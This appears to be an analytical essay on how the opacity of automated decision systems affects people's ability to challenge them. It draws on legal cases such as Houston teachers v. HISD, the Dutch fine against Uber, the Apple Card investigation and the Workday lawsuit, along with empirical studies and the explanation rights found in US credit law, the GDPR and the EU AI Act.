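The second teacher's rating is too low, although every figure in her own file is correct. To find the error, she would need to check her colleagues' data. Houston's school district told teachers that correcting one person's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other rating.

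SAS also withheld the equations and source code from the teachers as trade secrets, and Education Week (2017) reported that the district could not see how the company calculated the scores either. Even if SAS had published everything, few teachers would have had the expertise to follow such a complex statistical model, which used years of test results from a whole district.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered "the use of privately developed algorithms to terminate public school teachers". Under the US Constitution, a government employer must follow a fair procedure before taking away a job in which someone has a protected interest. Smith ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that they were denied a fair procedure, because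 they had no meaningful way to check whether the company SAS had calculated their scores correctly. He rejected their argument that the ratings were too irrational for a government to use at all.

Smith wrote that when a secret algorithm denies people a fair procedure, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy of using it. He did not find that any score was wrong or order SAS to reveal its secrets. Wisconsin's court could accept secrecy more easily because Loomis could check the answers behind his scores and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. Houston's teachers could check much less, and they could lose their jobs because of their ratings.

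The two sides settled in October 2017, before the case went to trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores as long as those scores remained unverifiable. According to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), it also agreed to set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

In this case opacity clearly blocked correction, since a teacher with a wrong score could not have proved it was wrong. No one knows whether it hid many wrong scores. A teacher given the rules and her own inputs still could not have checked her score, because she would also have needed the data on other classes. An independent expert with access to all the data could have checked the ratings without publishing students' results. The teachers also complained that the system gave low scores to people who taught English learners or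 high achievers. If so, the model was measuring the wrong thing, and even an accurate calculation would have been unfair to them.

### Drivers whom Uber's software shut out

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people by itself. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the rule covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and an employee who merely approves every score does not count as human involvement.

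In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking this rule. The authority's findings appear in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily shut drivers out of their accounts when it suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low. It permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were shut out, and the company had not told them enough about the automatic decisions. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations.

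Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

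The authority's findings concern how Uber made the decisions, not how many of the drivers were innocent of fraud or would have kept their accounts after a proper review. According to Sterling, the reasons for suspecting fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. If a driver took a longer route because the police had closed a road, software that compares only distances might suspend him, while an employee who asked about the route could clear it up in a few minutes. In that case, the lack of a human check would have caused the wrong suspension, and opacity would have prolonged it if the driver did not know which trip had raised suspicion.

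Neither part of the case depends on a model too complex to understand. A rule that closes accounts below a certain rating is simple, and publishing it would warn drivers, but it wouldn't help a driver whose customers had rated him unfairly. For suspected fraud, a company has a better reason to keep some signals secret, since cheats could learn to avoid them. The driver on the longer route needs the trip record and someone with the power to restore his account quickly, but he doesn't need to know every signal.

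The drivers' own efforts to get information helped bring about the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, had helped French drivers request data about the decisions that affected their work. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a human rights association complained to France's data protection authority in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and the much larger fine followed nearly three years later. Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that three earlier Dutch fines against the company were still unresolved. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action seeking compensation for the drivers, who receive none of the money from a regulator's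 fine.

### The Apple Card complaints

People may also suspect discrimination because nobody will explain a decision to them. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service staff could not explain the difference and referred to the algorithm. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said his limit was ten times his wife's.

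Goldman Sachs issued the Apple Card and made the credit decisions. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated the bank and published its findings in March 2021. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit histories generally got similar results. But the department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had damaged people's trust in the decisions.

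Much of the confusion came from the difference between a couple's finances and each person's credit record. A husband and wife may share all their money while most of the loans and cards are in his name. If she is only an authorised user of his card, a lender need not treat the account as hers. She might reasonably think they should get the same credit limit, and if the bank tells her only that an algorithm decided, she has no reason to change her mind.

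The bank gave the department ordinary reasons for its decisions, such as credit scores and existing debts, and it could have given customers the same reasons without publishing its model. Neither trade secrecy nor complexity prevented a useful answer in these cases. Better explanations would not have raised a correctly calculated credit limit, but they would have prevented some of the suspicion and might have helped a customer find a mistake in her credit file.

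The finding covers only one state and only discrimination that the law forbids. A lender may lawfully rely on a person's own credit history, even if past inequality has left many women with a shorter one. Some people would call that unfair even if the lender explained it clearly.

The Apple Card case shows that opacity can produce a convincing suspicion of discrimination where investigators then find none. It also shows why a company's assurance is not enough to dispel that suspicion. Hansson could not have told from two credit limits whether the lender was biased, and reading the formula might not have helped. A model that never uses an applicant's sex can still put women at a disadvantage through other inputs, so the investigators had to compare results for large numbers of applicants.

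### Derek Mobley's rejections

Nobody has yet established whether similar suspicions about the software company Workday are justified. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its hiring algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. Mobley says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says that employers control their own hiring.

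The case has continued despite several attempts to end it. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. In 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026. These included disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, a position the judge called "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. These rulings only allow the claims to go ahead, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated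 against anyone.

Whether a hundred rejections are strong evidence depends on how competitive the jobs were. If each application had a 2 percent chance of leading to an interview, and the results were independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. With a 5 percent chance each time, it would be 0.6 percent. The results may not be independent, though. If the same software ranks an applicant for every job, a single harmless-looking quirk, such as misreading the dates on his résumé, could get him rejected everywhere. That would harm him badly even if the quirk affected people of every age and race equally.

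Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp (2020), in *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that secrecy about hiring software keeps candidates from showing discrimination. None of the popular hiring software companies they looked at gave the public access to its algorithms or concrete information on how it reduced bias. This supports the claim that secrecy could hide discrimination, but it doesn't show how much discrimination there is.

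Applicants sometimes expose discrimination by hiring software. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal regulator, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over software that rejected older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing. Stewart attributes the case's success to evidence of how the software had treated different people. One woman applied with her real birth date and was rejected, then sent an otherwise identical application with a later birth date and got an interview. The rule that the EEOC described was a simple age limit, so disclosing it would have exposed the discrimination immediately.

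Disclosure would probably be less conclusive in the Workday case. Workday's tools could disadvantage older applicants without using their age, for example by weighing graduation dates or gaps in employment, and employers can set their own requirements. Mobley would need records showing whether the software or an employer rejected each application. To show a pattern, he and the other applicants would also need to compare how often the tools passed over similarly qualified people of different ages, races and disability status. Costa and colleagues propose making employers publish transparency reports on their hiring algorithms, which could let civil rights groups look for such patterns before an applicant has been rejected a hundred times.

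## Does the whole record of cases show that opacity causes harm?

A few famous disputes, such as those over Robodebt, COMPAS and Workday, cannot show how often opacity harms other people. To get a broader picture, Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. They come from 19 countries and concern work, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and insurance, and online platforms.

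Stewart searched legal databases for terms such as "algorithm" and "risk assessment", reviewed about 800 results, and added enforcement actions by US regulators and cases from academics, journalists and campaign groups. Stewart included a case only if an algorithm had played a material role in a decision against someone and someone had formally tried to challenge it. The collection therefore leaves out people who never learned about the algorithm, or who knew about it but gave up before making a formal challenge.

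### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart distinguishes five points at which a challenge can break down, each with its own remedy.

| What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The person gets no reason | A firm rejects an application without comment | A duty to explain |
| The person gets a reason but cannot check it | A lender cites "insufficient credit history" but shows no records | Access to evidence |
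| The person has evidence but nowhere to take it | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal | A right to appeal |
| The appeal has no clear standards | Reviewers can decide however they like | Published standards and past rulings |
| The person wins but nothing changes | A credit bureau admits an error and leaves it on file | A duty to correct |

Stewart uses "opacity" only to mean being given no reason, and considers it the main barrier in 7 percent of the cases, or about 12. The main barrier in 126 cases was a lack of evidence, which is 75 percent of the total, though the paper gives 74.

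The 7 percent figure makes opacity look like a minor problem because it depends on this narrow definition. Loomis knew his scores and his answers but not the secret weights, and Stewart treats this as a lack of evidence rather than as opacity. If secrecy counts as opacity, many of the 126 cases involve opacity. Stewart also warns that the percentages reflect which problems reach court, and people who get no reason for a decision may never learn that they have grounds to sue. The percentages describe what stood in the way of a challenge, not what made the original decision wrong.

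The 75 percent figure also needs careful interpretation. According to Stewart, people had at least some access to evidence in 140 of the 168 cases, so in at least 98 cases they must have had some access even though lack of evidence was the main barrier. This makes sense if people struggled to get evidence at first and obtained it later through a lawsuit or a regulator.

### Winning with and without evidence

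Stewart then compared how cases ended by how much access the challengers had. Challengers with full access got the input data, the system's outputs, and either its logic or comparable cases. Those with partial access had outputs or could infer patterns from overall results. A challenge succeeded if it led to a judgment, a court order, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. The success rates below exclude pending cases.

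| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Pending | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six failures with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Evidence does little to help someone whose claim the law does not recognise. Excluding these lawsuits, the success rate with full access is 100 percent (45 out of 45), whereas Stewart gives 97 percent. The only success without evidence came in California, where the unemployment agency reversed mass account lockouts after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

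Stewart also checked whether people who got better explanations had better results. Among people with evidence, the success rate was 94 percent with a detailed explanation, 92 percent with a partial one and 94 percent with none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. Stewart concludes that being able to verify a decision matters far more than what the organisation says about it. That may be right, but four cases are very weak support. Even if a detailed explanation had given each person an even chance of winning, all four would lose one time in sixteen.

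The totals in the table do not match Stewart's list of cases, which contains 94 successes in 101 finished cases with access and 1 in 14 without. The success rates hardly change, at 93 and 7 percent. A more worrying inconsistency is that Stewart describes challenges involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as cases where people had evidence and still lost, but lists all three as cases where they had none. The no-access group is so small that a few judgement calls about classification can change its success rate a lot.

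### Why evidence and success go together

Stewart coded every case alone. Two weeks later, Stewart recoded 50 of them and gave the same rating for access in 47. This shows that Stewart was consistent, but not that another researcher would have agreed.

One coding rule probably exaggerates the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the software penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could only say that the system was biased. People with a specific claim are more likely to win anyway, so the rule tends to count likely winners as having access. It cannot explain the whole gap, because without the partial-access cases, challengers still succeeded in 45 of 51 cases with full access and 1 of 11 with none.

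Selection is a bigger problem. Judges may grant access to evidence more readily when a case looks strong, and people may drop a case when the evidence doesn't help them. Suppose 100 people have strong claims and 100 have weak ones, and that access to evidence makes no difference to the outcome. Strong claims succeed 90 percent of the time and weak ones 10 percent. If 90 of the people with strong claims get access but only 10 of those with weak claims do, the results are as follows.

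| | Strong claims | Weak claims | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access | 90 | 10 | 81 + 1 = 82 | 82% |
| Without access | 10 | 90 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 18% |

A gap of 64 percentage points appears even though the evidence helped nobody.

Regulators, who can choose their cases and demand documents, had access in all 34 of their finished cases. A fairer comparison is among people who had a private lawyer or represented themselves, who won 17 of 23 cases with evidence and 1 of 9 without. The gap is still large, but a lawyer with limited money also has good reason to take only strong cases.

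Stewart lists Robodebt as a success with full access, citing the Royal Commission, but the government had ended the scheme years before the commission published its documents. Stewart's successes also include Amazon's decision to scrap its résumé-screening tool, which followed an internal review, and the Apple Card investigation, which found no unlawful discrimination. Neither is an example of a wronged person using evidence to get a decision reversed.

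More evidence might not have won the losing cases either. Of the 13 losses without access in Stewart's list, three were drivers' cases that involved arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Two others were complaints that the US Federal Trade Commission did not act on.

Stewart calls the finding "diagnostic rather than causal" and says that the association almost certainly reflects selection effects. The cases show that people without evidence rarely win, but they don't show how many more would win if they had it. Even if evidence were proven to help people win, that would show only that opacity keeps wrong decisions from being corrected, not that it causes them.

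### Algorithms that organisations gave up

Opacity could also do harm by keeping a bad system in use for longer. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to make organisations give up an algorithm. At the time of the study, 24 of the algorithms had been dropped by at least one organisation.

Many of the harmful algorithms had run for months or years before the public found out. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before a public report revealed it. Missouri, by contrast, announced its plan to use an algorithm to allocate home care before putting it into use. This gave legal aid groups and researchers time to estimate, with help from nurses, how it would affect 1,200 patients. Johnson and colleagues found that after such early announcements, some organisations dropped an algorithm before it could harm anyone.

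Publicity could also end a system quickly. Oregon decided to halt a four-year pilot of a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it.

These cases suggest that secrecy delays correction, but the algorithms also differed in other ways. Consumer products were abandoned sooner than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. Consumers could see that something was wrong, which may explain the difference, but a chatbot is also easier to switch off than a formula that a welfare office depends on. Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly by how much public information was available, so the most secret systems are probably missing. They also note that organisations may have had undisclosed reasons for abandoning an algorithm, such as cost.

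Delay matters because ending an algorithm rarely helps the people it has already affected. In most of the cases where an organisation stopped using a system, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that it had reconsidered past decisions. One exception was Idaho, where a settlement restored the home care budgets that an algorithm had cut. The lawyers worked about 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to get that settlement.

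Some of the campaigns objected to the use of a system rather than to its opacity. Tenants in a Brooklyn apartment complex fought their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrance. They knew what the system was for and did not want it, so explaining how it matched faces would not have addressed their objection.

### Systems that did not work

Many harmful systems, such as Michigan's fraud software, don't work. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2022 with a classification of AI failures based on 283 publicly reported incidents, a number given in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). People debating whether a system is fair or explainable can overlook whether it does its job at all.

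However, opacity can help keep a faulty system in use. Johnson and colleagues describe a model for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic supplied to several hundred US hospitals. Epic overhauled it after independent investigations revealed flaws. Hospitals might have noticed those flaws sooner if they had seen independent test results, although opacity did not create them.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent analysis of AI incidents. The researchers combined three public databases into 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026, and looked closely at 1,901 that involved companies with filings at the US financial regulator. In about 42 percent of these, a system made errors, broke down or came under attack, which the researchers call system failures, a category based on Raji's work. Such failures are more common among these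 companies' incidents than in the databases as a whole, so the share would be different for AI in general.

These figures cannot show how often opacity caused the harm, because Allmendinger and colleagues sorted incidents by the kind of harm. For example, a secret hiring tool that rejected older applicants would count as discrimination whether or not the secrecy had kept them from noticing the discrimination.

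*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a scheme for recording the technical causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database, such as insufficient training data. The database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. But a technical cause would not show that an official had accepted a bad score because she did not know what it was based on. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases also mostly hold general information, and companies often do not share the details needed to identify causes more precisely.

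The databases also depend on someone noticing the harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that two of the main databases rely mostly on news and trade media. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date a harm began with the date under which a database listed it, where both were known. The harm had typically begun 117 days earlier. For a quarter of these incidents the gap was 485 days or more, and the figures exclude harms that were never discovered.

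### Rare harm or hidden harm?

The evidence is thin and fits two opposite views, one of which is that opacity rarely harms anyone. When courts and inquiries examined the best-known scandals, they mostly found bad rules, bad data and officials who ignored warnings. Arkansas, where secrecy clearly hid mistakes in the software, looks more like an exception.

The other view is that opacity hides the harm it causes. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite reports of US state governments that did not tell people about a decision, explain it properly or say how to appeal. Even people who know they have been wronged may lack the time, money or knowledge of their rights to go to court. Lyons and colleagues also describe a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against the removal of content or a similar decision. Many had received no instructions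 for appealing, or no reply, and few such people will appear in a collection of lawsuits.

But a lack of complaints is also what we would expect if there were no harm, so it is not evidence of hidden harm. Checks that cover everyone are more informative because they do not depend on who complains. Michigan's review of its automatic fraud findings showed that nearly all of them were wrong, while New York's Apple Card investigation cleared the bank of discrimination. Both reviews began because people already suspected a problem, so they cannot show which result is more common among opaque systems.

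To find out, researchers would need to pick systems at random from a complete list of those in use, then recheck a random sample of each system's decisions, including ones nobody had challenged. For example, a welfare office might make 10,000 decisions a year and correct 20 of them after complaints. If reviewers recheck 500 and find one mistake, there are probably about 20 in total, and the office is correcting most of them. If they find 25, there are probably about 500, and the office is correcting only 4 percent.

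This would reveal hidden mistakes, but not whether opacity had produced or hidden them. To find out, the office could show the reasons for a score to some officials, chosen at random, and only the score to the rest. If the officials who saw the reasons made fewer mistakes, opacity had been producing wrong decisions.

The office could also randomly divide the people affected into three groups. One would get the usual letter, another would also get the reasons for the decision, and the last would get the letter, the reasons and the records behind them. Reviewers would recheck decisions in every group, whether or not anyone had complained. If people who got reasons challenged more of the wrong decisions, opacity had kept people from noticing those mistakes. If they challenged more but won only when they also had the records, people had lacked the evidence they needed to get mistakes corrected.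 If all three groups got the same share of mistakes corrected, the office would have to look for another obstacle, such as a slow appeal process.

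## What do legal rights to an explanation give people?

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and European law now entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions. The main rules differ in what triggers them and how much a person can find out.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
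| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses or cuts credit | The lender's main reasons | In force |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Software alone makes a decision with serious effects | An explanation on request | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | A lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer | An explanation on request and a review | National laws due to apply since 20 November 2026 |
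| EU AI Act | A decision relies on an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 |

### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to answer a complete application. If it refuses, it must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. Saying only that her score was too low is not enough. These requirements apply whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision.

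The official commentary on Regulation B explains how a lender that uses a scoring system can choose which reasons to give a rejected applicant. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. It then lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. The commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons.

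These two comparisons can produce different letters. Compared with the average applicant, the invented loan applicant lost 1.2 points for missed payments and 0.5 for income, so the lender would probably list both. Now suppose that applicants who only just pass have, on average, an income of 40 (the same as hers), a debt ratio of 0.25 and no missed payments, for a score of exactly 0. Compared with them, she lost 1.5 points for the missed payment and none for income, so the lender would list only the missed payment.

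Either letter would point her towards the mistake in her file, but could be very brief. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. According to the commentary, it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. It must also name a factor that seems unrelated to repaying a loan, but does not have to justify using it.

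She can check the record itself under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, it has to name the bureau. She then has 60 days to ask for a free copy, and she can dispute any error, which the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. Together the two laws give her a reason and the evidence behind it, and someone with a namesake needs both.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, tried to stop lenders from using complex models as an excuse for not explaining their decisions. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers the reasons lenders owe for decisions based on complex algorithms. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders against simply ticking the nearest reason on a sample form. For example, a lender that rejected an applicant because of her profession could not just put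 "insufficient projected income".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give specific reasons, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. So the withdrawal gave lenders no new defence, but applicants can no longer cite the circulars as the regulator's current view.

On the same day, the CFPB withdrew a 2021 opinion on credit bureaus that match records by name alone, and a 2022 circular on how thoroughly bureaus must investigate disputes. For someone who shares a name with another person, this guidance may have mattered more than the circulars about reasons. Knowing why she was refused will not help her much if the bureau investigates her dispute by matching the names again.

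Americans have no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, except in credit decisions. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates, while a Colorado law will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A rejected job applicant such as Derek Mobley usually has to sue to find out more.

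### The argument over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, under which the Dutch authority fined Uber, restricts fully automated decisions. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

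Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data. Someone subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The organisation normally has a month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require it to give people similar information without being asked, around the time it obtains their data.

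None of these articles uses the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital does not create a right by itself.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people only a right to be informed about how a system works in general. Lawmakers had considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it in the preamble. Articles 13 and 14, which apply before there is any decision to explain, also use the same words about "logic" as Article 15. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) recounts that others, including Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, thought the GDPR did create a right to explanation.

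Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied to Wachter and her colleagues later that year. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the recipient exercise her rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system differs so much from explaining its decisions, since someone who knows how a scorecard works and which numbers went into it can work out why she was turned down.

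Wachter and Mittelstadt, writing with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), repeated that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation, and added that even a binding right would cover few decisions. They recommended telling people what would have changed the decision, which a company can do without revealing how its model works.

### Whose decision was it?

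The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, addressed these questions in two cases about credit scores. In the first, a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal how much weight it gave each factor. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. If that was right, OQ could not get an explanation from either of them, because SCHUFA had no duty to give one and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

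In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on a German court's account that a poor score nearly always led lenders to refuse a loan. The result might be different if loan officers regularly overruled the scores.

This helps applicants whose lender follows an outside score, but it may not help people whom an algorithm selects for investigation. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) gives the example of public bodies that use an algorithm to flag suspected fraud and leave the investigation to officials. Article 22 does not usually cover such decisions. Rotterdam's welfare recipients were in this position, and a court would have had to decide whether selecting someone for investigation was itself a decision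 with a serious enough effect.

### A phone contract in Vienna

In the second case, an Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her credit too poor. When she asked how, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed her credit as very good, which contradicted the refusal.

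In October 2019 an Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not telling CK enough. The agency gave her nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered the information sufficient. CK went to court again. An expert advised the judges that she needed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

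The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it had produced. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had argued, that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling settled the dispute over whether the right exists, at least for decisions that Article 22 covers.

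The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the calculation is too complex. It also cannot just send her a formula or a list of every step, because neither would be concise or easy to understand. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and her colleagues had proposed when they denied that the right existed.

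If the invented lender were in Europe and used only software to decide, it could tell the applicant that she needed an income of 66. It would also have to tell her that it had used her payment record, and she could ask to see the record and have it corrected. These rights would work well for fixing a mistake in her own data.

Legal rights to an explanation protect people less well against a false explanation. The Vienna court asked whether CK must be able to check what the agency told her, since otherwise any company could send incorrect information. The CJEU required the agency to explain the difference between the good score and the refusal, but did not give her a general right to everything she would need to check that explanation.

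Metikoš (*A Procedural Sedative*, 2025) concludes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This seems too strong, because a company that sends an inaccurate explanation has not described what it "actually applied". But Metikoš is right that companies choose what goes into their explanations and have a reason to leave out anything that could reveal wrongdoing. CK noticed a problem because the agency's information contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a false but plausible explanation, she might never have questioned it.

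Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country cannot exclude access in advance like this. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

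Metikoš worries that this procedure will let companies delay, because the authorities already have too much to do. CK's experience supports the worry. The CJEU's ruling came more than five years after she first won in court, and it left the Vienna court to decide exactly what the agency had to tell her.

### Newer rules for credit and AI

Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies to more lending decisions than the GDPR does. It applies when the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the lender's software doesn't decide alone or have a decisive influence. A consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the result.

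EU countries had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, so it is too early to see how lenders respond. Górski thinks the directive solves the problem of scope but is vague about what an explanation must contain. For example, the "logic" could mean the factors a lender considers for everyone, the factors that decided one case, or the whole formula.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three layers of duties in the AI Act for high-risk systems. The first two require developers to document how the system works and to give deployers instructions for interpreting its output. Only the third, in Article 86, applies to the person affected, who can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

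Article 86 covers decisions in areas such as hiring, education, public benefits, policing and migration. It applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because it also applies only where no other EU law gives her the same right, Górski thinks people refused credit will have to use the Consumer Credit Directive instead.

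Commentators disagree about how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR. One legal blog post, *Right to explanation*, finds that the two cover almost the same decisions. AlgoSoc says Article 86 could fill a considerable gap, because it also applies when software only advises an official. That could help someone like Pepita Ceelie, whom Rotterdam investigated after a model gave her a high score. It probably wouldn't have helped Australians who received Robodebt notices, because the AI Act doesn't treat simple rules written by people as AI.

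AlgoSoc also warns that deployers may avoid the duty by arguing that their system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares work for a human decision-maker. But the Act does not allow this exemption for systems that profile people, which would include many that score them.

For now, delays are a bigger obstacle than exemptions. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment took effect six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not postpone Article 86, so the article formally applies already. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk will not apply to the relevant areas until 2 December 2027. People therefore seem unable to use Article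 86 before then, although a court could disagree.

People affected by older systems may wait longer. If an organisation puts a high-risk system into use before December 2027, the Act will apply only once the system's design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the final deadline is 2 August 2030. A city that began scoring welfare recipients in 2026 might therefore not owe them an explanation under Article 86 until then.

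### What people have obtained

In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) examined GDPR cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. The cases mainly concerned which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain and how to balance the right against other interests. Metikoš and Ausloos expect the same questions to arise under the AI Act, which leaves many of them unanswered.

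Some people asked for source code or the exact formula behind a credit score. According to Górski, who draws on Metikoš and Ausloos's work, the courts generally found that the GDPR does not entitle people to enough information to recalculate their scores. People could still learn what kinds of data a company used, which factors mattered most and what part automation played. An appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

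How useful overall weights are depends on the model. In the invented lender's scorecard, the weights are nearly the whole formula, so an applicant who also had her own data could work out her score. In Rotterdam's model, no input had a fixed weight, so an average weight might not describe how that input affected any particular recipient. These rulings may also be out of date, since the CJEU now requires companies to explain the result as well as the system.

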